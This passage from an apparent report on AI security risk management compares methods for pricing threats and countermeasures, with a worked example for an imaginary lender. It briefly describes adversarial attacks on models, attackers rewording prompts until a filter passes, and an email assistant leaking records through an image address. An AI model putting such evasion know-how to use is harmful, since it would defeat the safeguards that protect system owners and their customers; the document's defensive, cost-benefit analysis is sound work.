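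Two systems share the top score of 7.48, and two others share 5.984, which is exactly 80% of 7.48. One explanation is that FRAME gave evasion the same likelihood, 0.748, in all four cases, and only the owners' severity ratings differed. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers kept the questionnaire answers confidential. If so, the likelihood didn't distinguish between emails, photographs, reviews and product descriptions, and the scores' three decimal places overstate the method's precision.

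The experts found one gap and recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who sends many. In all five systems where evasion ranked first, the attacker submits one variation after another and watches the results, so the omission could affect the top of the ranking.

Shapira and colleagues also show how a countermeasure might change the scores. They assume that retraining the review model on adversarial examples would cut the success rate of evasion to 30%, and multiply the original score of 5.984 by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so this method counts success twice. If half of all attempts succeeded both before and after retraining, the formula would halve the score even though the countermeasure had achieved nothing. Replacing the old success rate with the new one would avoid this.

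### Why FRAME can't rank poisoning against ransomware

The 33 questions don't cover how often anyone attempts an attack. The only one about frequency concerns how often the owner retrains the model. The formula has no term for attempts either, so its "likelihood" is closer to the chance that an attack would succeed if someone tried it. Two lenders with identical models and identical answers would get identical scores, even if criminals targeted one every month and the other once a decade.

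Feasibility might partly indicate how often an attack will be attempted, since attackers tend to prefer easy methods. That is a fair reason to use FRAME to rank one threat actor's attacks on one model. But it doesn't justify using FRAME to compare those attacks with ransomware, because the feasibility scores are only relative. If the lender made every attack on its fraud model half as feasible, the most feasible one would still score 1.

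The lender could still use FRAME to get a list of the attacks that the lender's deployment allows and the published success rates for those near the top. It would then have to adjust those rates for its own defences and estimate the number of attempts per year and the damage in dollars. It could then calculate an expected annual loss and compare it with the one for ransomware.

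## Choosing countermeasures within a budget

To choose countermeasures, a manager has to estimate how much each one would lower the expected losses and compare that with its cost. Ranking risks by expected annual loss isn't enough, because the largest risk may be expensive to reduce, while a cheap change of settings could remove most of a smaller one.

### The cost-benefit rule

A countermeasure is worth buying if it lowers the total expected annual loss across the register by more than it costs per year. The yearly cost includes the purchase price spread over the years of use, the staff time to run it, and the cost of any accuracy the model loses.

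Even a small loss of accuracy can make a countermeasure too expensive. The online retailer's expected annual loss from attacks on its refund model is €12,100. Suppose its engineers believe adversarial training would halve the likelihood of a successful attack, saving €6,050 a year. The extra computation and testing would cost €10,000 a year. The retrained model would also refuse five more honest claims a day out of 10,000, and each mistake costs €5 to correct, which adds €9,125 a year. Accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, but that alone would cost more than the attacks the training prevents.

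The retailer can also calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify the total cost of €19,125. Adversarial training halves the likelihood of a €110,000 loss, so it pays for itself at about 0.35 attacks a year, or one every three years. The retailer expects one every nine years, so attacks would have to be more than three times as frequent as it estimates for adversarial training to be worthwhile.

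The rule covers the whole register because one purchase can affect several risks. The insurer's login keys made both poisoning and ransomware less likely, so a team that considered only attacks on models would undervalue them.

### Why reductions overlap

The retailer expects to lose €81,000 a year to ransomware. If login keys halved the likelihood of an attack and faster backups halved the damage, either measure alone would save €40,500 a year. Together they would save €60,750, less than the sum of the two, because the backups would halve a loss that the keys had already halved. A third option is a daily limit on automatic refunds, which would halve the damage from an attack on the refund model.

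| Purchase | Loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login keys | €40,500 | €15,000 | €25,500 |
| Faster backups | €40,500 | €22,000 | €18,500 |
| Refund limit | €6,050 | €2,000 | €4,050 |
| Keys and backups | €60,750 | €37,000 | €23,750 |
| Keys and refund limit | €46,550 | €17,000 | €29,550 |
| All three | €66,800 | €39,000 | €27,800 |

The backups look like a better purchase than the refund limit until the retailer buys the keys. With the keys in place, the backups would save only €20,250 a year for €22,000, so the best combination is the keys and the refund limit. A retailer that couldn't survive a €900,000 loss might still buy the backups, because the keys make such a loss less likely but don't reduce its size.

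Two countermeasures can overlap almost completely. If login keys and a course on phishing both stop only attacks that begin with a stolen password, the course may add almost nothing once the keys are in use. Other countermeasures depend on each other. Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, and an analyst can't investigate an attack that left no record.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives a general formula for the expected loss under a set of countermeasures. For each scenario, the analyst multiplies the probability by the loss and by the chance that harm still occurs with all the chosen countermeasures in place. She then adds these results to the losses that the countermeasures themselves cause. The scenarios must not overlap, or she will count some losses twice. She may set the remaining chance of harm to zero only if someone has shown that a countermeasure blocks the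 scenario completely, so an incomplete patch or a proposed control does not qualify. Attackers may also shift to the remaining scenarios.

Finding the best combination of countermeasures within a budget is a version of the knapsack problem in mathematics. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) assumes that a firm can implement each countermeasure at one of several levels or not at all, and defines effectiveness for the whole combination. If a firm is only deciding whether to buy each of ten countermeasures, there are 1,024 combinations, few enough to test in a spreadsheet.

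Getting the estimates is harder than solving the optimisation problem. *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (2025) notes that many optimisation methods handle the controls' properties well but neglect the people who have to choose them. In the small healthcare example in *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020), the knapsack calculation selected the same two controls, each at its lowest level, for budgets of both 40 and 100. The calculation also does not account for the attacker's behaviour.

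### The Gordon–Loeb model

The table treats each countermeasure as something the retailer buys whole. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend if it can spend any amount. Their model covers one set of information, such as a customer list, and has four main quantities:

- *L* is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one.
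- *v* is the chance that an attempt succeeds without further spending.
- *z* is the amount of further spending.
- *S*(*z*, *v*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after that spending.

The expected net benefit of the spending is:

[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *L* − *z*

The firm should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each additional dollar achieves less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes the information perfectly safe. They analysed two families of formulas for *S* that meet these assumptions, and in both the best investment is always less than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss *vL*.

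In one of their examples, *L* is $400,000 and *S* is *v* ÷ (0.00001*z* + 1). If *v* is 0.5, the firm expects to lose $200,000 with no investment. (The paper prints 0.52, but its results match 0.5.) The best investment is $41,421, or 20.7% of the expected loss. It lowers an attack's chance of success to about 0.35 and the expected loss to about $141,000, for a net benefit of about $17,000.

For the second family, with the same loss and the same productivity of spending, the firm should spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, or above about 0.7, because protection costs too much for what it achieves. A model that outsiders can almost always fool may be above the upper threshold. Its owner might do better to have staff check large payments than to pay for a slightly more robust model.

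The 37% limit depends on assumptions that people often omit when they quote it. Gordon and Loeb assume a single threat, no fixed costs, and a firm that can't affect how often attackers try. They also assume the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average losses, so their model doesn't cover catastrophic ones. The limit applies to spending beyond existing protection, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) also states, so a firm can't use it to judge whether its total security budget is too large.

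Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit held for every formula that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it doesn't. He considered threats that a firm can remove completely if it spends enough. Suppose the expected loss is €100,000, full protection also costs €100,000, and the remaining risk is proportional to the square of the unspent share. Spending €50,000 then leaves a quarter of the risk and minimizes the total of spending and expected loss. Willemson found formulas that meet the original conditions and bring the best investment arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped a condition about the formula's smoothness, the best investment could approach 100%.

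A manager therefore shouldn't reject a countermeasure just because it costs more than 37% of the expected loss. A €90,000 purchase that reliably removes an expected annual loss of €100,000 passes the cost-benefit rule if nothing cheaper would remove it.

The model also has limited use for a shared register. Gordon and Loeb didn't model one investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, as login keys and logging usually do. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes the model as a tool for evaluating independent technical controls, but threat intelligence is useful mainly because it makes other controls work better.

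### Scoring countermeasures by the assets they protect

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) takes a different approach, which requires no estimate of how often attacks happen. It lists 31 evaluation factors, measures or practices that contribute to security. Seven concern data, seven the model, seven the environment in which it runs, and ten the organisation's general security. The factors include backups, incident response, labelling quality and the use of several models that vote on an answer.

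An assessor gives each factor an implementation score from 0 to 1, using written descriptions as a guide. Labelling, for example, gets the lowest score if an outside firm did it and nobody checked the result, and the highest if someone checked every label.

The score counts for more when the factor is more important. Each factor has fixed base weights from 0 to 5 for its contribution to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate weights for preparing for an incident (proactive) and responding to one (reactive). The organisation removes factors that don't apply and documents its reasons. It then gives each asset or task a value from 1 to 100 and rates, from 0 to 5, how much each factor helps protect it, a step called mapping.

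Breier and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three factors and four assets. This is how the factors share the proactive protection of asset 1's confidentiality:

| Factor | Base weight | Mapping to asset 1 | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, such as load balancing | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, such as well-protected data storage | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 3, such as robust model training | 4 | 5 | 20 | 0.83 |

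The products add up to 24, so factor 2's share is 4 ÷ 24 and factor 3's is 20 ÷ 24. To get the protection score, the assessor multiplies each share by the factor's implementation score and adds the results. If the organisation had half implemented factor 2 and fully implemented factor 3, the score would be:

0.17 × 0.5 + 0.83 × 1 = 0.92

She then multiplies the protection score by the asset's share of the total value, which is 45 out of 165 for asset 1. The sum over all four assets is the total coverage for proactive confidentiality, on a scale from 0 to 1. She repeats this for the other five combinations of security property and type of protection. She can vary one implementation score at a time to see which factors affect the totals most and therefore need the most careful evaluation.

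The last step takes cost into account. Fully implementing the three factors costs 15,000, 30,000 and 12,000 units, respectively. Breier and colleagues model the cost of partial implementation with a curve that rises steeply at first, flattens in the middle and rises steeply again near full implementation. They then look for the implementation scores that give the lowest ratio of total cost to total coverage. Requiring a score of at least 0.1 for each factor, they find an optimum of 0.8 for factor 1 and 0.7 for the other two.

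### Testing the method

That optimum comes mostly from the shape of the cost curve. If *S* is a factor's implementation score, the published formula sets its cost at 4*S*³ − 6*S*² + 3*S* times the price of full implementation. For a single factor, coverage is proportional to *S*, so cost divided by coverage is proportional to:

4*S*² − 6*S* + 3

This expression is lowest at *S* = 0.75, whatever the asset or the price. Someone following the method would implement a backup three-quarters of the way whether its price was €1,000 or €1 million. If the scores can move only in steps of 0.1, then 0.7 and 0.8 are equally good. Scores can end up far from 0.75 if some factors offer much better value than others, but the three in the example offer similar coverage for their price. Factor 1 offers slightly more, which is enough to move its score to 0.8.

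Breier and colleagues say the curve's shape is typical but give no cost data to support this. Under their formula, the first tenth of the implementation scale costs 24% of the full price, while the tenth from 0.45 to 0.55 costs 0.1%. Few security managers would find those costs realistic. Some measures, such as removing an assistant's permission to send email, also can't usefully be three-quarters complete.

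The larger gap is that the method doesn't account for how likely an attack is. If attempts to poison the retailer's model rose from one a century to one a month, every score would stay the same. The optimal choice of countermeasures would also stay the same if every asset became a hundred times more valuable, because the method uses only their relative values. It therefore can't show whether the retailer should spend all 57,000 units or nothing.

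The shares are also relative, so weak protection can look complete. In the example, factor 2 is the only factor that protects the confidentiality of asset 4, the most valuable asset. Factor 2 has a proactive base weight of only 2 out of 5 and a mapping of 1 out of 5, but it gets a share of 1.00 because no other factor contributes. Fully implementing it would give asset 4 a perfect protection score.

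A firm can still use the 31 factors to find gaps, and the written levels help two assessors mean the same thing by "partly implemented". Breier and colleagues also allow minimum scores for individual factors, so good backups can't hide poor access control. The firm could then use the implementation scores to help estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, and combine that estimate with the number of attempts and the damage.

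### General and specific countermeasures

The factors include both general security measures and ones that apply only to models. The two kinds tend to differ in how many lines of the register they affect:

| Countermeasure | Risks it mainly affects | Main effect | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Password theft, ransomware, tampering with data, theft of the model file | Fewer successful attacks | Administration, delays for staff |
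| Logging and monitoring | Nearly all | Earlier detection | Storage, analysts' time |
| Backups, including old models | Ransomware, poisoning | Faster recovery | Storage, recovery tests |
| Supplier checks | Compromised software, poisoned models and data | Fewer successful attacks | Staff time, less choice |
| Adversarial training | Evasion | Fewer successful attacks | Computation, accuracy |
| Data provenance | Poisoning | Earlier discovery, easier clean-up | Record-keeping |
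| Query limits | Model extraction, evasion by trial and error | Slower attacks | Inconvenience to heavy users |
| Differential privacy | Privacy attacks | Less leakage per record | Accuracy |
| Restricted tool access | Prompt injection | Less damage | A less useful assistant |

The best-measured general countermeasure is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, such as a login key, as well as a password. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) estimates that attackers compromised 0.0079% of commercial accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without, a reduction of about 99.2%. The paper's higher figure of 99.99% is the share of MFA accounts that stayed safe, but almost 99% of accounts without MFA also stayed safe. People who turn on MFA may be more careful in other ways, so MFA may not account for the whole difference.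 It also doesn't stop attackers who exploit software flaws, which were a more common way in than abused credentials in Verizon's data.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) tests a UK set of baseline protections, and some additional ones, against 45 reconstructed incidents. Logging and monitoring could have hindered the attacker in 26 of them, and backups could have helped in the nine ransomware cases. Researchers inferred these results by reconstructing what would have happened, and did not compare firms with and without each control.

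Nagaraja and Bahsi's exploitability score reflects only how easy an attack is. They deliberately leave out logs, alerts and audits, because these measures limit losses after a break-in instead of making one harder. A manager who chose countermeasures by that score alone would never buy them, even though they can halve the loss by shortening an attack from 14 days to seven.

### Returns on protecting a language model

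*Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems* (Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings, 2025) is one of the few studies to compare defences for language models in monetary terms. The researchers built a question-answering service that looked up documents and passed them to a small DeepSeek model. The document store held 100,000 lines of invented names and US social security numbers. They attacked the service with Garak, an automated testing tool, using five kinds of attack, including prompt injection and attempts to extract the personal data.

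For each kind of attack, they estimated the chance of success as (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* trials. This avoids treating an attack as impossible just because it never worked in the test. They combined these chances with losses based on IBM's breach-cost figures in 10,000 simulated trials. Without defences, the total expected loss was $313,000. They assumed that each defence cost $30,000 and divided the reduction in loss by that sum:

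| Defence | Reduction in loss per dollar |
|---|---|
| Access control that withholds documents from unauthorised users | $9.83 |
| Software that removes names and numbers from retrieved documents | $5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails, which checks the model's answers against written rules | $0.05 |

Measures that keep sensitive data away from the model rank above guardrails, which inspect its output. But the researchers simulated access control by making the personal data unavailable to everyone. A real service would still have to give the data to authorised users, and someone who stole an employee's login could ask for it. The result leaves out that risk and the staff time needed to maintain the access rules. The guardrails may also have done poorly because of how the researchers set them up, since Moulton and colleagues note that such systems depend heavily on their configuration.

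The returns are also per attack scenario, not per year. If $30,000 is the yearly cost and the firm expects one such set of attacks every ten years, the yearly return on access control falls from $9.83 to $0.98 per dollar, so the best defence in the study would return slightly less than it costs. The equal prices are a simplification too. If the software that removes names cost $15,000 instead of $30,000, its return would double to $11.94 per dollar and it would rank first.

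Access control works less well if a language model makes the decisions. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports tests of models trained to grant or deny requests according to an employee's role. One version of Google's small Gemma 3 model granted 20.8% of unauthorised requests and denied 5.3% of valid ones. Another version, which either answered the question or refused, granted half of the unauthorised requests. Ordinary software that checks permissions before the model receives a document doesn't make this kind of mistake, though someone still has to set the permissions correctly.

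Recent evidence on the cost of other specific countermeasures is mostly qualitative. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers services like the one Moulton and colleagues built. It finds that access control, differential privacy and encryption commonly make the service less useful, slower or worse at finding documents, but its general assessment doesn't put a price on those losses. A firm can measure them by running protected and unprotected versions of its own system on the same ordinary requests and pricing the extra mistakes, as the retailer did for refused claims.

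### Attackers who adapt

Tests usually overstate a defence's benefit if the attacks weren't designed to get past it. Moulton and colleagues used Garak's standard attacks for everything except the personal data, for which they wrote their own. A criminal who knows about a filter can keep rewording a prompt until one version passes. Researchers similarly tailored their attacks to each defence when they circumvented 13 published defences against evasion.

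Suppose a filter on the retailer's chatbot blocks 90% of standard malicious prompts but only 40% of those written to get past it. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three tailored prompts has a 94% chance of getting at least one through. The 90% figure would be nearly useless for estimating protection against that attacker, though the filter would still stop many careless ones.

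Countermeasures that remove an ability from the system hold up better than those that have to recognise an attack. If the chatbot has no permission to issue refunds, no prompt can make it issue one. *Practical LLM Security* (Black Hat slides, 2024) similarly argues that designers should keep the model inside its own security boundary, because it chooses its words partly at random and even an improbable failure will happen eventually. An attacker may still find another route. The email assistant, for example, could leak records through an image address even after its developer had cut off other network access.

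Query limits and adversarial training fall between these two extremes. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, but each account takes time or money to set up. Adversarial training makes a model resist attacks like those in its training data, but an attacker may find a different kind. Unless researchers have tested a defence against people who knew how it worked, a firm applying the cost-benefit rule should treat the published effect as an upper limit.

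### One baseline for everyone

An organisation can avoid much of this estimation by adopting the same minimum protections as everyone else. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) set out such a minimum in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from the UK and US cybersecurity agencies and on a UK government code of practice. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

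The standard has 13 principles, covering the period from a system's design to its disposal. ETSI (2025) counted 72 separately trackable principles in the specification that preceded it. Among other things, the standard requires organisations to:

- keep an inventory of their AI assets and how these connect
- give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs
- protect any query interface they offer to outsiders, for example by limiting the rate of queries
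- record where public training data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it
- prepare and test plans for handling incidents and recovering from them.

Requiring a record of training data is an inexpensive measure that can reduce the damage from an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. ETSI expects that developers will usually discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore recommends, but doesn't require, that the record include details such as a web page's address and the date the developer collected the data. If someone reports that a public web page contained poisoned examples, the developer can use these details to check whether its model learned from that page. Without them, it might have to retrain the model as a precaution.

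Conforming to the standard doesn't guarantee that a measure is effective. ETSI marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should". Operators "shall" log what users and the system do, but only "should" analyse the logs for signs of an attack. A firm could therefore meet the logging requirement without ever reading its logs.

The main advantage of a baseline is that a firm can adopt it without knowing how often anyone poisons a model. It suits small firms with no risk analysts, and buyers can ask every supplier to meet the same requirements. It can also protect people whose losses a firm would ignore. Under the cost-benefit rule, a hospital that counts only its own costs might spend nothing to prevent a leak that mainly harms patients, but a baseline can require protection anyway. Analysing a cheap measure may also cost more than buying it. If the refund limit costs €2,000 a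 year and assessing it would take an analyst three days at €800 a day, the retailer might as well adopt it.

A baseline is much less help with setting priorities. A firm whose only model sorts internal mail gets the same list as one whose model approves loans. Firms that follow several frameworks also have to work out which entries match, and the lists can be long. Voicu (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, counts 243 control objectives in the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue for AI alone. Annex A of ISO 27001 and NIST's planned COSAiS overlays are similar lists. A firm can't tell from any of these catalogues whether to spend its next €20,000 on backups or on data checks.

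Besides setting uniform protections, the ETSI standard requires developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own systems. It lets operators consider implementation costs and their tolerance for risk when they apply controls. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite those controls.

The two approaches therefore complement each other fairly well. A firm can adopt the cheap measures that affect many risks as a baseline and do the calculation only for countermeasures that are expensive or make the model less accurate. The standard leaves several of these decisions to the firm. It requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify how strong an attack, and none of its provisions mentions adversarial training or differential privacy. The retailer would have to decide whether the added protection justifies wrongly refusing five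 more customers a day.

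## A worked assessment of a lender's systems

An imaginary online lender makes consumer loans in the euro area. Customers apply through its website, and a fraud classifier trained on past loans passes most applications and flags the suspicious ones. Unlike the lender that retrained its model every month on card payments, this one trains its classifier only on loans that borrowers have had time to repay or default on. A language-model assistant answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. The lender's security manager has €200,000 a year to spend. All the figures for the lender are illustrative, including the effects of the countermeasures.

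### The register

The manager lists six risks and calculates each one's expected annual loss:

| Risk | Events a year | Damage per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 0.10 | €4 million | €400,000 |
| Stolen customer records | 0.15 | €2 million | €300,000 |
| Evasion of the fraud classifier | 12 | €15,000 | €180,000 |
| Prompt injection of the assistant | 0.5 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
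| Poisoning of the fraud classifier | 0.02 | €1.5 million | €30,000 |
| Extraction of the fraud classifier | 0.05 | €200,000 | €10,000 |
| **Total** | | | **€1,020,000** |

If a ransomware gang also copies customers' records, the manager counts the whole cost under ransomware, so the second row covers only thefts without encryption. A fraudster might evade the classifier by changing the stated income until the application passes, and the lender then loses an average of €15,000 on the loan. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) found that models for detecting card fraud are vulnerable to such attacks even from people who can't see inside them, but the estimate of 12 a year comes from the lender's own investigators.

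The poisoning estimate is mostly judgement. A fraud ring could plant a pattern in the training data by taking out loans and repaying them, though this is slow and costs interest. Someone could also break in and edit the stored data. The analysts estimate one successful attack every 50 years, but they consider anything from one every 200 years to one every 5 years plausible.

Surveys provide a rough check on the two largest damage figures. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in Financial Services 2025* (2025) gives an average recovery cost of $1.74 million, down from $2.58 million a year earlier, so the €4 million estimate for a ransomware attack may be too high unless lost business accounts for the difference. At €1.7 million an attack, ransomware would cost the lender €170,000 a year and rank third, behind stolen records and evasion. The average of $4.99 million in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach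 Report 2026* (2026) suggests that the €2 million estimate for stolen records may be too low. At €5 million a theft, stolen records would cost €750,000 a year and rank first.

The manager keeps her own estimates for now and notes both alternatives. She also doesn't use ransom payments to estimate the damage. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that the average recovery cost rose in the past year even though the median ransom payment fell.

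### Spending €200,000

The manager has five options. The last two columns show what each would achieve if the lender bought it alone:

| Option | Yearly cost | Effect on expected loss | Loss avoided per year | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger login and access control | €120,000 | Ransomware −40%, stolen records −60%, poisoning −50% | €355,000 | €235,000 |
| Manual review of large loans | €60,000 | Evasion −60% | €108,000 | €48,000 |
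| Adversarial training | €90,000 | Evasion −30% | €54,000 | −€36,000 |
| Limiting the assistant to the logged-in customer's data | €20,000 | Prompt injection −80% | €80,000 | €60,000 |
| Query limits | €5,000 | Extraction −50% | €5,000 | €0 |

Access control, manual review and the limits on the assistant together cost exactly €200,000. They affect different rows of the register, so their savings don't overlap and the manager can add them:

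€355,000 + €108,000 + €80,000 = €543,000 a year

No other combination within the budget avoids as much loss. The lender's remaining expected loss is €477,000 a year, and its net benefit is €343,000.

A larger budget would achieve little with these options. Once staff review large loans, adversarial training would save only €21,600 a year at a cost of €90,000. If the finance director cut the budget to €140,000, the manager should drop the manual review, which saves €1.80 for every euro spent, compared with almost €3 for access control and €4 for the limits on the assistant.

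Query limits only break even, but the table may undervalue them because they could also slow evasion by trial and error. If the limits prevented even one €15,000 fraud a year that the reviewers would have missed, they would be worth buying. The manager doesn't count this benefit because she has no evidence for its size.

The effects of the other options also need evidence. Claims Journal (2026) reports that 92% of the organisations in IBM's latest study that suffered an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. On its own, this figure doesn't support the 60% reduction in stolen records, because it doesn't show what share of organisations *without* a breach also lacked those controls. If that share was also 92%, the finding would not be evidence that the controls prevent breaches.

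### The case for access control in a shorter register

If the data scientists kept a separate register of attacks on the lender's models, it would contain four risks with a total expected loss of €320,000 a year. Access control would reduce only one of them, poisoning, by halving its expected loss of €30,000 a year. The team would reject the control because it costs €120,000 a year and would save only €15,000.

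In the full register, the same purchase saves €355,000 and is the best one available. The two conventional risks account for 96% of its benefit. The data scientists' arithmetic is correct, but their register leaves out most of that benefit.

Separate registers do the most harm when each team also has its own budget. Suppose the lender gives the data scientists and the network engineers €100,000 each. The engineers can see that access control is worthwhile, but they can't afford it. The data scientists buy the manual review and the limits on the assistant, and have little use for the remaining €20,000. The lender avoids losses of €188,000 a year instead of €543,000, although the total budget hasn't changed.

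Access control would be worthwhile in the data scientists' register only if poisoning succeeded at least 0.16 times a year, or about once every six years. That rate is eight times the analysts' estimate.

### How wrong the estimates can be

The manager now needs to find out which mistakes in her estimates would change the decision. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's guidance on public spending, uses "switching value" for the point at which a change in one estimate would stop an option being good value. It requires officials to calculate these values for at least their preferred option. In HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an imaginary project with an initial cost of £2 million would stop being worthwhile if that cost rose to about £2.58 million.

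For a countermeasure that affects one risk, the switching value of the event's frequency is:

Break-even frequency = yearly cost ÷ (share of loss removed × damage per event)

The limits on the assistant save more than they cost if prompt injection would otherwise succeed more than once every eight years (0.125 times a year). The lender expects a successful attack every two years without them, so its estimate could be four times too high without changing the decision.

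Access control affects three risks, so the manager tests whether it is worth buying by leaving one risk at a time out of the calculation. It would still save €195,000 a year without ransomware and €175,000 without thefts of records, both more than its cost of €120,000. Her doubts about the damage from ransomware therefore don't affect the purchase, though they could change which risk comes first in the register.

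Manual review has the smallest margin. It needs to face about 6.7 frauds a year to pay for itself, compared with the estimated 12. It also has to prevent at least a third of the loss from evasion, and fraudsters can adapt to avoid it. If staff review only loans above €10,000, a fraud ring could apply for several loans of €9,000. If this cut the effect of the review from 60% to 30%, the lender would spend €60,000 a year to save €54,000. The manager can reduce this risk by keeping the threshold secret, changing it occasionally and having staff review a few smaller loans at random.

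Planners also tend to be too hopeful about both costs and benefits, which HM Treasury calls optimism bias and requires officials to correct for. If every cost were 20% higher and every saving 20% lower, all three purchases would still be worthwhile. But they would cost €240,000, so the manager would have to find more money or give up the manual review.

### Poisoning and the provenance check

The analysts can't rank poisoning with any confidence because it has the widest range of estimates in the register. At 0.005 attacks a year, the expected loss is €7,500 and poisoning ranks last, below extraction. At 0.2 attacks a year, the expected loss is €300,000 and poisoning ranks joint second with stolen records.

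They can still decide whether to buy a particular countermeasure. Suppose a supplier offers a provenance check on the training data, which costs €40,000 a year and removes 70% of the loss from poisoning. On its own, it would break even at:

€40,000 ÷ (0.7 × €1.5 million) = 0.038 attacks a year

Access control already halves the loss from poisoning, which leaves the check less to prevent. The break-even frequency doubles:

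€40,000 ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 × €1.5 million) = 0.076 attacks a year

This is the frequency before any countermeasures, and equals one successful attack every 13 years. The analysts expect one every 50 years, so the manager rejects the check. She no longer has to ask them for the exact frequency of poisoning, only whether they think it is above or below 0.076.

The true threshold is probably higher. Access control mostly stops people who would break in and edit the data. The remaining attacks come largely from rings that take out loans and repay them. A provenance check would find nothing wrong with those loans because they are genuine, so it might remove much less than 70% of the remaining loss.

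The threshold also assumes that the lender can find another €40,000. Within the €200,000 budget, the check would have to replace the manual review, which has a net benefit of €48,000 a year. Even if the check removed 70% of the remaining loss, poisoning would have to succeed about 0.17 times a year to justify replacing the review.

The board might want the check for reasons that aren't in the register, such as being able to show a regulator what data the model was trained on. HM Treasury suggests working out how much such a benefit would have to be worth to justify the cost. With access control in place, the check would save €10,500 a year, so the board would have to value the check's other benefits at €29,500 or more.

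### When adversarial training would pay

Adversarial training costs €90,000 a year and removes 30% of the loss from evasion. On its own, it breaks even at:

€90,000 ÷ (0.3 × €15,000) = 20 successful frauds a year

With manual review, 40% of the loss remains and the threshold rises to 50 frauds a year, above the 12 the lender expects. Raff and colleagues also use the rate of attacks and the cost of each to judge when a robust model is worth building.

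The 12 frauds are only those that investigators recognised. A fraudster who never repays can look like an ordinary borrower who ran out of money. If the lender overlooks one fraud for every two it finds, the true number is 18 a year, which is close to the threshold of 20 but still far below 50.

The 30% reduction is another uncertain estimate. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence on nearly 400,000 loans from the US platform Lending Club. Its models predict whether a borrower will default, which is a different task from detecting fraud, but the data is similar. The paper restricted the attacks to details an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income and existing debts.

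One of their models was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained one version normally, one on examples from a gradient-based attack, and one on a mixture of attacks. The versions caught these shares of the loans that ended in default:

| Training | Unaltered applications | Gradient-based attack | Random extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76% | 66% | 74% |
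| Gradient-based attack only | 68% | 94% | 66% |
| Mixture of attacks | 75% | 95% | 73% |

Training on one attack gave excellent protection against that attack but made the model miss more defaults when the researchers pushed some values to random extremes. On unaltered applications, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6% because the model rejected fewer good borrowers, but it also caught fewer bad ones, which the accuracy figures don't show. Niewzwaag and colleagues note that missing a default usually costs a lender more than rejecting someone who would have repaid. Training on a mixture of attacks mostly avoided this problem.

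The results of 94% and 95% probably overstate the protection a lender would get. The same versions scored much lower on unaltered applications, even though the attack should make defaults harder to spot. The researchers explain that their attack shifts the figures by a fixed amount, so the model can learn to recognise the shift itself. Real fraudsters wouldn't all change their figures by the same amount. Niewzwaag and colleagues also point out that their attacks leave out the checks lenders make on applicants, and they recommend combining adversarial training with plausibility rules and outside verification.

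The lender's 30% could therefore be far too low or too high, but the manager can reject adversarial training without a better estimate. After manual review, only €72,000 a year of evasion losses remain, so adding adversarial training would cost more than it saved even if it stopped every remaining fraud. If adversarial training removed 84% of the loss, it would be a better purchase than manual review on its own, but adversarial training and access control would together cost €210,000, which is over budget.

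### The decision record

The manager writes down what the lender decided and why, so that someone else can later check the reasoning. NIST's report IR 8286B, updated in February 2025, describes adding each risk's priority, the chosen response and its projected cost to the risk register. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) requires banks and many other financial firms to keep an inventory of the risks they have accepted, with a justification for accepting each one and a review at least once a year.

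That regulation supplements the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, payment institutions and crowdfunding platforms, among others. DORA doesn't list non-bank lenders as such, so whether it applies to this lender depends on its licence. The lender can use the requirements as a template in either case:

| Risk | Expected annual loss after the purchases | Decision | Reopen if |
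|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | €240,000 | Buy access control; board accepts the rest | A recovery test fails, or serious attempts double |
| Stolen records | €120,000 | Buy access control; board accepts the rest | A new system or supplier holds customer records |
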